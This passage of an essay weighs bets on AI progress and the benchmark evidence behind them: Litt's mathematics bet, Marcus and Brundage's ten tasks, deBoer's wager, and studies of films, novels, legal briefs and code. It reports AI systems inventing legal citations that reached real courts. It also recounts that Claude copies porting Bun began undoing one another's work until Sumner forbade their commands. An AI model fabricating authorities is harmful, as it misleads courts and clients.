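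| Standard | Papers as good as the *Annals* of 2025 | Better than most professional mathematicians |
| Definitions and conjectures | Only as far as the papers need them | Explicitly included |
| Traders' forecast of success | 63% (April 2026) | 30% (August 2025) |

Traders on Manifold gave Litt, who was also the judge, a 63% chance of losing the bet in October 2025 and a 56% chance in December, when his own estimate was still around 25%. At 63%, he could expect to lose $380 on average. One trader complained that people on Manifold went along with whatever the big labs claimed in their marketing, but on this question the traders' instincts proved more reliable than Litt's close knowledge of the field.

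### The concession

Within weeks of the podcast, Litt wrote in his February essay that he now expected to lose. He had been adjusting his timelines slowly for a year, but admitted that he had also misjudged how capable existing models were, "let alone near-future models". He thought the mistake showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content, which had mostly been cautious. He still doubted that models could ask the right question or invent a concept as important as the ones that reorganized his field, but pointed out that hardly any mathematician could do that either.

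In an early 2026 trial, AI systems tried to prove ten small theorems from mathematicians' unreleased papers, and Litt told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that they had done better than he expected. In July an AI helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reported that Litt posted at 2 a.m. that he could not stop laughing. The counterexample alone would not have met the terms of the bet, because on the podcast Litt had specifically excluded a system that finds "one weird example" that refutes a major conjecture but cannot regularly produce work of that quality.

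On August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems. Litt conceded within about a week. He told Be Giant that AI had not yet met the terms but that he expected it to "very soon". The *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-generated paper.

The ten results easily met the bet's cost limit. OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices, or $200 each. If failed attempts cost the same, the model could have failed 499 times for each success and stayed within $100,000. The results' fields were a bigger obstacle to winning the bet, because OpenAI listed areas such as group theory, coding theory and high-dimensional geometry, but not number theory.

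Quality is harder to settle. Solving an old problem does not guarantee an *Annals* paper. Litt and Aaron Landesman had solved a 40-year-old problem but did not publish the solution there because, once they had it, it did not seem interesting enough. Litt thought the fairest way to find out whether a proof contained a really new idea might be to wait five years and count the results that grew out of it, but the bet's deadline did not allow that. He also knew how tempting it is to decide that a problem was easy once AI has solved it. His test was whether he would be excited if a person had written the same proof.

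Litt therefore conceded based on a forecast, as Barnett had done in 2023. He was the judge, had years left and was giving up $750, so there is little reason to doubt his sincerity. Losing at these odds would not by itself show that he had been wrong, since a person who gives many events a 25% chance should see about a quarter of them happen. But his timing was well off. If a 25% chance over five years were spread evenly, only about 7 of the 25 percentage points would fall in the first 17 months, and he presumably thought the early months less likely than the later ones.

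He told Be Giant that he had expected progress to be slower, and he gave two specific reasons for the error. First, he had expected models to do mathematics more or less as people do, so that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models were very good at certain kinds of work, which made up "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. Second, he had correctly noticed that the models lacked abilities that a person with their knowledge would have, and had concluded that they would need those abilities before they could do good research. Some turned out to be easier to acquire than he thought, and others were unnecessary because the models were so far beyond people in other ways that they could compensate.

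This second error also occurs outside mathematics. Vitor made a similar one about pictures when he thought that getting five prompts right would require a complete artificial intelligence. A skeptic can be right that a system lacks some human ability and still lose the bet if the task does not require that ability.

### What Litt thinks AI still lacks

Litt has not taken back most of his list. In September 2026, a month after the concession, he discussed it with the investor Lisha Li. *Daniel Litt*, a summary of the conversation by Li and Litt (2026), credits the models with impressive work, including an autonomous solution to a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. They can work through long calculations, combine known techniques and search enormous spaces. They still struggle with intuition, building theories, picking the right questions and understanding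 how the parts of a subject fit together.

These are close to the abilities he had looked for in January, and the bet never measured them directly. His question for July 2028 covers at least some of them, since AI has to be better than most professionals at making definitions and conjectures as well as proving theorems. It is therefore a better test of what he still believes than the bet was, but the outcome will depend more on his judgment, because no standard for a good definition is as familiar as acceptance by a leading journal.

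The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude announced in November came close to the exception in the bet, which was for an AI that found a proof autonomously. Two independent groups said they had full confidence in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. But in Alpöge's account, which Zvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had already combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right general setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. This is surely detailed guidance from a specialist with a doctorate from Princeton.

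The result fits what Litt wrote in March 2025, that AI would quite likely have a part in a top paper but would not write one alone. Still, a strict reading of "autonomously" would only have delayed his loss. Claude did much more of the work than the word "involved" suggests, and Litt had promised to give Besiroglu the benefit of the doubt.

### Marcus and Nathan Young on robotaxis

In October 2026, Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who has worked for years on AI for formal mathematics, recalled a bet with Marcus, which he dated to October 2022. Marcus's bet with Nathan Young, a forecaster, compares Tesla's progress on robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, with that of Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Metaculus's question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) opened in June 2025 and closes on December 31, 2026, and Metaculus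 expects to settle it by March 1, 2027.

In November 2025, eight forecasters gave Marcus a 65.6% chance of winning and Young 26.5%, with 8% for some other outcome. If the other outcome cancels the bet, Young would need stakes of about 5:2 in his favor to break even on those numbers. The estimate is a weak guide to who is ahead in December 2026, because it came from so few people and is over a year old.

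Because the bet compares two companies, its result can't establish whether either has solved driving. One could win with a service that still fails in snow, and both could do well even though one bettor loses. Marcus's long criticism of Musk's forecasts suggests that he backed Waymo. If so, a win for him would support his doubts about Tesla's promises but not a general doubt about driverless cars, since Waymo would have won by running them successfully.

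The robotaxi race between Waymo and Tesla might provide a little evidence about methods. Waymo's cars use laser sensors and detailed maps as well as cameras, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras and a large neural network. Marcus has long argued that deep learning works best as one tool among several, and Waymo's approach is closer to that. But Waymo also depends heavily on neural networks, and it started years earlier with a different business plan, so the race is a poor test of the two designs.

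### Freddie deBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, challenged Alexander, who had won the picture bet, to a new one covering the next three years. DeBoer thought a wager was the only way left to get anyone to take skepticism seriously. Unlike the bets on pictures, exams and mathematics papers, his offer concerns AI's economic effects rather than its capabilities.

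DeBoer's rule is to consider evidence of what AI is doing now but not predictions of what it will do. He compared the forecasts about AI to the wild claims that scientists once made for the Human Genome Project, and argued that "tomorrow will be mostly like today" is always the safest assumption. People who predict exponential economic growth or a world without work are making extraordinary claims, he wrote, so they have to prove them. He complained that journalists had instead put the burden of proof on the few doubters.

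His main example was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. By deBoer's account, Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code between June and September 2025, and nobody serious believed in February 2026 that it wrote even half. A missed date is a fair reason to discount a forecaster's next prediction, particularly when his company benefits from the excitement. It is weaker evidence about whether the change is coming, because a forecast that is a year too early can still be much closer than one that expects no change.

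Caplan had started from much the same assumption as deBoer, that most promises about new technology come to little, and it led him to underestimate how well AI would do on his midterms. DeBoer may be more accurate about the economy. AI can improve from a D to an A on an exam within months, but before it changes the number of jobs, companies have to buy it, reorganize work around it and decide what to do with the people who used to do that work. Employers, customers and regulators can all slow this down. AI could pass eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks by the end of 2027 and still have only a modest effect on employment by early 2029.

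This also means Alexander could turn the offer down without giving up any forecast about what AI will be able to do. He does expect large effects, though. DeBoer chose him partly because he helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast over a few years. Someone who thinks the scenario is likely should expect the economy to look different within three years, but someone who thinks it is only possible could reasonably refuse even odds.

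Economic bets are easier to judge because governments publish employment and output figures anyway, but those figures don't show whether AI caused a change. A recession unrelated to AI could raise unemployment and make deBoer look wrong, and a boom in data center construction could raise output before AI had replaced much work. Bettors can reduce this problem by choosing thresholds well outside the normal range, but the bet then tests only extreme predictions and leaves out the more moderate view that AI will change many jobs without causing a crisis.

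A separate bet on whether the AI market will crash by the end of 2026 involves Marcus Abramovitch, not Gary Marcus.

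## The ten tasks so far: films, novels, obituaries, legal briefs, books and screenplays

Marcus and Brundage's bet has about a year left. Six of its ten tasks involve following a story or writing a document, and academic tests are relevant to all six. But researchers take months to publish, so their results lag behind the newest models, and processing a whole film is expensive, so they often test a company's smaller models. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against Brundage than it seems, unless the same failure persists across generations of models.

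### Following a new film

Marcus and Brundage require the system to follow a new mainstream film without reading reviews first, summarize it without spoilers, and explain how the characters' conflicts and motivations change.

The film has to be new because models can answer some questions about old films without seeing them. For *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026), Bamman, Chang and colleagues wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about 61 popular films made in 1963 or earlier. Given only each film's title and year, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each answered about 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

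The researchers threw out enough questions to bring those scores down to the guessing rate, then had smaller models watch the films. The best was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which answered 61.1% correctly when it had the whole film with sound but only 39.3% when it had 256 still frames. Human viewers scored 82.0%. The 21-point gap is approximate because the people answered questions about just ten of the films, apparently before the researchers removed any questions. Some questions also go beyond the bet. One is about where the camera stands in *His Girl Friday* as the heroine enters a room, which a person can easily miss while still following the story.

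The final round of the contest described in *SF20K Competition 2025* (Ghermi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used amateur short films released while the contest was running, from July to October 2025, so no model could have learned about them. Entrants' systems answered questions in their own words, and an AI model graded the answers. The best system got 65.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 59.7% without any special engineering, and people got 91.7%. GPT-5-mini got only 14.7% without seeing the films, so guessing was little help. But the films in this benchmark average 12 minutes, and a feature gives a system far more to keep track of. On 53 full films, the best model in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) trailed people by 20.3 points.

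Questions about how a character changes seem to be harder still. *LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) used AI to generate more than 6,300 questions from the screenplays of 94 films released since 2023. Many of the questions are about what a character believes and why. To explain how Logan's trust in Wade develops in *Deadpool & Wolverine*, for example, a viewer has to connect a promise in minute 35, Wade's admission in minute 61 that he may not be able to keep it, and Logan's discovery in minute 112 that it will not come true. The best system given the video, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with subtitles added, included only 28% of the points needed for a complete answer.

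That result is a poor guide to what is possible by the end of 2027. Shaar and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. The models also received only one frame every five seconds and no audio. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger OpenAI model, wrote the questions and checked the required points against the screenplays, but the researchers did not test it on the films.

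Commercial models have their own weaknesses. *CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on clips of up to five minutes, and Gemini 3 Pro did best, answering 67.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly. It could tell fairly well when someone was speaking, but the boxes it drew around the speaker's face overlapped with the correct ones by less than 8%. Some of this may be difficulty drawing boxes rather than failure to identify who is talking. But a system that attributes lines to the wrong character, as could easily happen in a crowded scene, will get the motives wrong too.

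The best evidence for Brundage is the speed of improvement. In a yearly competition, the top score on multiple-choice questions about videos rose from 81.2% in 2025 to 91.4% in 2026, according to *Perception Test 2026* (2026). The videos were not films, however. Better engineering also helps. The winning team in Ghermi and colleagues' contest built its system around a small model that described the film shot by shot, and the system did as well as a model more than 30 times larger that took in the frames and subtitles directly. The judges may consider what a modest budget could build, so such gains count in Brundage's favor.

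The requirement to "know when to laugh" needs interpretation. In *Timing In stand-up Comedy* (2026), researchers used recordings of 90 stand-up shows to try to predict whether the audience would start laughing within the next two seconds. The best predictor was whether the audience had just been laughing, and the comedian's words and movements added almost nothing. The exact moment of a laugh is therefore a bad test, and judges would do better to ask which scenes are meant to be funny and why.

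Models have also struggled with humor. In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025), models explained the jokes in cartoon captions, and on the hardest ones the best model missed more than 40% of the points experts expected. In *When Jokes Cross the Line* (2026), models including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had difficulty telling whether a YouTube Short was humorous. However, they had only transcripts, and much of a video's humor is in the delivery.

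A judge would still need to see one of the largest current models tested on a whole feature film, with both picture and sound, that came out after the model's training ended. Ordinary viewers should answer the same questions, since the people in these studies did not score 100% either. None of these studies tested whether a model can summarize a film without spoilers. This is probably one of the easier parts, but a judge would have to check it separately because a model that correctly answers questions about the ending could still give it away in a summary.

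### Answering questions about a new novel

The novel task resembles the film task but is probably easier, because a novel is already text. In Shaar and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6 included 47% of the required points when it read a film's screenplay and 28% when it watched the film. Again, the system may not read reviews, and it must "reliably" answer questions whose answers go beyond the literal text but would be clear to ordinary people.

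*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), the test closest to this wording, is now more than two years old. Readers of 67 novels published in 2023 and 2024 wrote pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. A model read the whole book, judged each claim separately, and got credit only if it was right about both, so random guessing would score 25%. Human readers found this easy. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 55.8% of the pairs right, and no open-weight model beat chance.

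One pair of claims on the website of the test, NoCha, shows why this was difficult. In the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*, a character named Nusis tries to work out what kind of portal a key opens. The true claim is that she fails despite her skills, and the false one is that she succeeds. She fails because the supposed key is actually the cure for a poison. A model that searches for the key may find the passage where she works on it, but it needs other parts of the book to identify the object.

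Newer models do better, though on a different test. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,124 questions about 103 full-length novels. Most struggled with books of this length, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, was an exception. The best system that searched the book for relevant passages scored 64.8%, and the Google and OpenAI models that accept the longest texts scored higher when given the whole book. The questions were probably harder than average, because *SagaScale* excluded every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book. Even so, a score somewhat above 65% is far from answering questions "reliably".

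There is also some evidence that AI can interpret a novel. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025), models read a novel and a passage of literary criticism with a quotation missing, and had to supply it. This requires understanding the critic's argument as well as remembering the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 62.5% right, and a human expert got 55.0% on a subset of the questions.

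But the novels were famous, so the model may have had help from its training data. Commercial models have seen some books so often that researchers could get them to reproduce long passages almost word for word, and in a few cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced whole books, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 well-known books that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text and from memory. The summaries from the text were usually better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, the ones from memory often won. A system can therefore do well on a test about classics without reading the book it is given.

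The bet avoids this problem by specifying new novels. A judge could settle the task by repeating the 2024 test with books published after the model's training ended, having ordinary readers write the questions, and including plausible false claims. The judge would also need to set a pass mark, since "reliably" doesn't specify one. The best systems have probably improved a lot since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the task requires no new ability, so of the six tasks this may be the one Brundage is most likely to win.

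### Obituaries without inventions

The biographies and obituaries must match the *New York Times* in length and quality and must not contain "obvious hallucinations that aren't grounded in reliable sources". This wording might allow a small error that only a specialist would notice, but it would rule out an invented marriage.

Researchers usually measure errors in long factual writing by splitting a text into separate claims and checking each one against a source. This gives an error rate per claim, which can make a system look better than a reader would find it. Suppose an obituary contains 60 facts, such as dates, jobs and relatives, and the system gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole obituary is free of errors is

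0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%.

At 99.9% accuracy per fact, the chance of getting every fact right rises to about 94%. Errors would not be independent, since a system that confuses two people with the same name will get many facts wrong. The calculation still shows why a low error rate on single facts may not be low enough.

Two results from 2026 give a rough idea of how accurate AI is when it works from sources, although both come from studies that used AI to write test questions about stories. In one, Du and colleagues had one model write questions and answers from Wikipedia pages and passages of the novels, and a second model confirm them by searching the web. The researchers checked a random 100 and found 95 fully correct. The models dated from 2025.

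Shaar and colleagues' process was closer to writing an obituary, because the AI had to put together what a character knew and when. GPT-5.6 Sol checked every claim against the screenplay and removed or rewrote those without support. Two people then checked 494 of the surviving claims, and for 80.4% of them, both judged the claim to be factually supported. The other fifth is a large share for claims that a strong model had already checked, though not all of them were errors, since in some cases only one of the two people had doubts.

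An obituary is easier in one way, because a system can compare many sources on the facts of a real life. It is harder in others, because the writer has to decide what mattered in that life, and *Times* reporters often telephone relatives and old colleagues. The judges will have to decide whether the system must find everything in published sources or may start from a file of notes, as a staff writer might.

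A fair test needs people whose obituaries have not yet appeared anywhere, or the system could paraphrase one. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) took a similar precaution by having five models write its abstract before the paper was released. For the bet, the judges could give a system reliable sources on perhaps 20 people who have recently died, have a fact-checker check every sentence, and mix the results with real *Times* obituaries for readers who do not know which is which. An AI that checks its own drafts against good sources may well pass this test by the end of 2027, but until the test is run, that prediction is mostly inferred from how well models write in general.

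### Legal briefs without invented cases

This task calls for "cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases". Hallucinated cases have become a familiar problem in real courts. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them (57%) from that year. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that even prominent law firms' filings still contained such errors in April 2026.

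These cases prove that AI systems still invent authorities and that people file the results without checking. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers and litigants wrote with AI in the same period. The tracker's 1,264 matters would be about 1.3% of 100,000 briefs, but only about 0.13% of a million. The count also leaves out invented authorities that nobody noticed and those that lawyers deleted before filing.

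A rising count could therefore mean that the models are getting worse, that more people are using them, or that judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake citations. A falling count would be just as ambiguous, because more careful checking by lawyers would reduce the errors that reach the courts even if the models didn't improve. California now requires its courts to adopt policies on hallucinated output, and the state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify the authorities they cite.

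To measure how often a model makes things up, researchers have to give it a set of tasks and count all the answers, good and bad. In a 2024 study of questions about federal court cases, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. Commercial legal research tools, which look up documents before they answer, did much better in an evaluation published in 2025, but they still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Companies had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations.

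Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) collected more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations and measured what share of the citations produced by successive GPT models were invented. The number of filings grew steadily, and the models' error rate did not consistently decline. *Commit or Abstain?* found that GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. This is the strongest evidence against Brundage on this task, because the failure has persisted across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

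The argument for Brundage is that an invented case is one of the easiest errors for a machine to catch. A program can look up each citation in a database of court decisions and reject any it can't find. A model that writes from memory needs this extra step, but the bet doesn't forbid it, and it would add very little work. A system that checks every citation before submitting the brief could plausibly avoid invented cases almost entirely.

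The commercial research tools also had access to real documents but still made errors. One reason is that a real case may not support the claim it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority supports it in the right court, at the right date and at the right stage of a case. A dissenting opinion, for example, is a real document but does not have the force of a ruling. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author had admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

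The bet explicitly forbids only invented cases, but the judges could hardly call a brief "cogent" if it misdescribed a real one, because the other side's lawyer would find the error and use it. The judges would need to see a set of complete briefs on new disputes, with an independent lawyer checking that each case exists and supports the point it is cited for. Other experienced lawyers should then compare the arguments with those in good human briefs without knowing who wrote them. The studies above measured citations, and even flawless citations are no evidence that the argument would persuade a court.

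### Why "caliber" is a matter of opinion

The bet requires the books to be "Pulitzer-caliber" and the screenplays to be "Oscar-caliber". A fact-checker can confirm that a case cited in a brief exists, but no measurement can show whether a novel deserves a prize, and the people who award the prizes sometimes disagree. In 2012 a Pulitzer jury nominated three novels for the fiction prize, and the board chose none of them.

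Readers disagree about writing partly because their tastes differ, so a larger sample would not remove all the disagreement. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) examined five collections of judgments on human and AI writing in *The Reader is the Metric*, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, including critics, students and members of the public. They measured 17 features of each story, such as coherence and sentence length, and worked out which features each reader valued. Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether AI wrote as well as people, and the paper traced much of this conflict to differences in taste. The choice of readers for a judging panel therefore partly determines the result.

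An AI judge doesn't get around this. *WebNovelBench* (2026) used one to score stories that 24 models wrote from synopses, and ranked them against more than 4,000 Chinese web novels on eight qualities. The researchers found that the method could distinguish celebrated human works from popular web novels and AI stories. This helps developers compare models cheaply, but a prize jury has no reason to agree with its scores.

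Having readers compare texts without knowing who wrote them can remove one source of bias. Some people will dislike any story they know a machine wrote, and others will be too impressed that a machine could write it at all. A blind test can show which of two passages a group of readers prefers, but not whether their preference is the right standard, and the result depends a great deal on who is reading.

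### Pulitzer-caliber books

In the largest of these comparisons, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers made 10,920 judgments between pairs of excerpts. When the AI worked from an ordinary prompt with examples, the trained readers preferred the human excerpts by odds of at least six to one. When judging quality, the general readers chose the AI's excerpt in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. They agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, while the trained readers agreed moderately well.

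The results changed when researchers fine-tuned the models by training them further on one author's books. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) gives the results by majority vote for both kinds of reader. The table shows how often each kind chose the human excerpt. Some of its figures are calculated from the differences that the researchers reported.

| How the AI produced its text | What readers compared | Experts chose the human | General readers chose the human |
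|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | Writing quality | 83% | 44% |
| Fine-tuning on one author | Writing quality | 38% | 31% |
| Prompt with examples | Closeness to the author's style | 72% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning on one author | Closeness to the author's style | 19% | 20% |

Experts strongly preferred the human writers before fine-tuning, but afterward they preferred the AI more often than not. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and overly ornate language that experts had used to spot machine writing. This is the best evidence that AI can reach a high literary standard, and it counts against the view that machine prose will always be recognizable.

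This experiment is still some way from the task in the bet. The readers saw only excerpts, and a novel has to sustain its characters and plot over hundreds of pages. The human competitors were trained writers, but few trained writers win Pulitzer Prizes. The AI was also imitating an established author, and readers might enjoy a book that reads just like a living novelist's work while a jury finds it derivative.

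A model that imitates an author may also copy. Commercial models can reproduce long passages from some books, so a judge would have to compare any submission with existing books before crediting the AI with its sentences. This matters most for a model fine-tuned on one author's work.

The AI must also write non-fiction on its own. A prize-winning work of history or journalism usually requires original research, such as interviews and documents that nobody has used before. The author must get thousands of facts right, and the results on shorter factual writing are not encouraging. A system could conceivably do some of the research by email and in digital archives, but the comparisons of fiction are no evidence that it can.

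The judges would need at least one complete novel and one complete work of non-fiction, with a record of what people did, including any sorting of drafts. Experienced critics could then read each book blind alongside several new human books of varying quality, including some that later become prize contenders. The human books would have to be unpublished manuscripts, because critics would probably recognize a famous book. People could still dispute the critics' taste after a clear win, but it would be far better evidence than a preference for short excerpts.

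### Oscar-caliber screenplays

A screenplay is shorter than a novel, which removes one obstacle. The scripts in Shaar and colleagues' collection average about 31,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, while the English novels in Du and colleagues' test average more than 250,000. Current models can easily process a whole script at once while revising it. A script also doesn't need the descriptive prose that experts disliked in AI fiction, although it depends more on dialogue and structure.

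There is little direct evidence on quality, and most of it concerns finished films. *Dream machine* (2026) describes the early results as mixed. *Lily*, a short film from Tunisia made with AI, won a $1 million prize in Dubai in January 2026, but the prize was only for AI films, so *Lily* did not have to compete with the best human work. Critics and audiences saw South Korea's first AI feature, *Run to the West*, in October 2025, and one reviewer described the experience as "testing the soul of cinema". *Dream machine* says many of these films show "technical ability without yet demonstrating cultural necessity".

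None of this gives a judge much evidence about whether AI can write a great script. A film can win a prize for its images even if the story is weak, and a person may have written the story. A bad film can also come from a good script. The fiction studies are probably a better guide to what AI can write, but they didn't test dialogue for actors or a plot that has to build over two hours.

The judges could test the screenplay task more directly than the book task, because a professional can read a script in an evening. They could mix several complete screenplays that AI wrote on its own with unproduced scripts by successful screenwriters, and ask Oscar voters to rate them without knowing the source. The system should succeed more than once, because one good score might be luck and the bet refers to "screenplays" in the plural. The main difficulty is that Oscar voters normally judge a screenplay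 after seeing the film, in which the actors and director may have improved the writing.

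## The ten tasks so far: video games, code, scientific discovery and formal proofs

A computer can do much of the checking for three of the other four tasks, namely games, code and formal proofs. These tasks best suit Brundage's argument about reinforcement learning, and AI made some of its fastest progress of 2026 on them.

### Learning a new video game

To pass the game task, a system must master the basics of "almost any new video game" within minutes or hours and then solve original puzzles in the game's world. It doesn't have to become an expert, but it can't rely on having seen the game before.

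The best evidence for Brundage comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to measure the gap between AI and people. The games are abstract, turn-based and come without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of them. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, who attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session.

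In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which the model has to write down anything it will need for later moves. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, which keep the model's earlier reasoning and compress old material. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that these features affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With them, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest setting. People had also been comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard setup. OpenAI had argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard setup understated what its models could do.

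The higher score is probably the right one for the bet, because the judges have to decide whether AI can do the task, not which company's model does best under equal conditions. A person playing a game also remembers the last few moves. In the 99.9% setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. In another trial, it could also write code, and it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat and a model of how the patrols moved.

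But ARC-AGI-3 covers a narrow range of games. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games' rules are deterministic, meaning that the same move always has the same effect, and that the games lack the open-endedness of the real world. A commercial game may involve luck, long conversations with characters, or enemies that don't wait while the player thinks. The results are therefore good evidence about AI's ability to solve original puzzles, but much weaker evidence about its ability to play "almost any new video game".

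The evidence from commercial games is mixed. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of playing Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of winning as often at the card game Slay the Spire 2 as a top player with 50 hours of practice. In August she reported on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI had reached the Pokémon milestone but not the Slay the Spire 2 one. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. In Slay the Spire 2, agents using software tailored to the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up.

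Neither forecast matches the bet. The Pokémon games are decades old and have many guides online. Cotra chose the second Slay the Spire partly because a model could probably have memorized more about the first. But a top player with 50 hours of practice is far beyond "the basics". An agent that wins six runs in ten has arguably mastered the basics, but tailored software helped it, and the bettors ruled out systems designed for a single task.

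A $10,000 challenge from the programmer vjeux, in *10k challenge*, comes much closer to the task's wording. The AI has to beat Gambonanza, a chess-inspired game that he finished in about two hours the first time he played. It gets one run, using only the screen and the mouse, and nobody may give it strategies for the game. If the game's strategies turn up in training data, he may switch to another game. One turn-based game with no clock can't represent almost all games. The judges would need perhaps 20 new releases of different kinds, including some that require quick reactions, and a designer to write new puzzles for each. Brundage may well win this task, but he could lose it on the fast games.

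### Translating half a million lines of code

The code task asks for more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, written from an ordinary-language description or through conversations with someone who is not an expert. The length is no longer much of an obstacle. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner had Claude translate Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner (2026) explained in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in managing memory, and that Rust catches many such mistakes before a program runs. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

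Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. He tried the method on three files, then applied it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers didn't see the translator's reasoning, because Sumner thought a model, like a person, would be too likely to approve its own work. At the peak, about 64 copies were running at once. After 11 days, the new version passed Bun's whole test suite on every platform, with no tests deleted or skipped.

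The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. They might have needed longer, because the original program usually keeps changing during a rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how this can turn a nine-month estimate into two years. By July, Willison (2026) had found the Rust version running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, apparently on millions of devices. The project fits easily within the $1 million and ten person-weeks per task that Marcus and Brundage suggested.

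### Why a port is not enough

Porting a program, or translating it into another language, is much easier to specify than building a new one. If Claude was unsure what Bun should do, it could look at what the old version did. The tests, which made more than a million checks, also carried over because Bun's developers had written them in a third language. Sumner knew the program better than anyone and could tell when something was going wrong. Two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began undoing one another's work, and he had to forbid the commands they were using.

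A non-expert has none of this. Suppose a florist asks for a program to manage orders. She may not think to say what should happen when two customers buy the last bouquet at the same moment, and she has no tests that would catch a mistake. The AI has to notice the gap and either ask her or make a sensible choice, and the port doesn't show that it can.

Even with these advantages, the translation introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults that the old version didn't have. One came from a line that looked the same in both languages. In Zig, the program always carried out an instruction inside a certain check, but Rust dropped the check from the released version and the instruction along with it. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, so there was about one known regression per 41,000 lines. If they were scattered at random, a stretch of 10,000 lines would contain none with probability

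e^(−10,000/41,000) ≈ 78%.

The chance of five such programs in a row without a regression would be about 30%. These figures are generous because they include only faults found within two months of the port and leave out bugs inherited from the old version.

Passing tests doesn't prove that a program has no bugs. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests. After the port, Sumner's team ran Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files) on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to around 15 more fixes.

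The only way to rule out bugs entirely is to write down precisely what a program should do and then prove that the code does it. Engineers have done this for some compilers, operating systems and cryptographic libraries. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes Claude Code as surprisingly good at such proofs, though Claude Code still needed guidance from an expert. But the florist can't check whether a page of symbolic logic describes the shop she has in mind, so even if the code were proven correct, the specification could be wrong.

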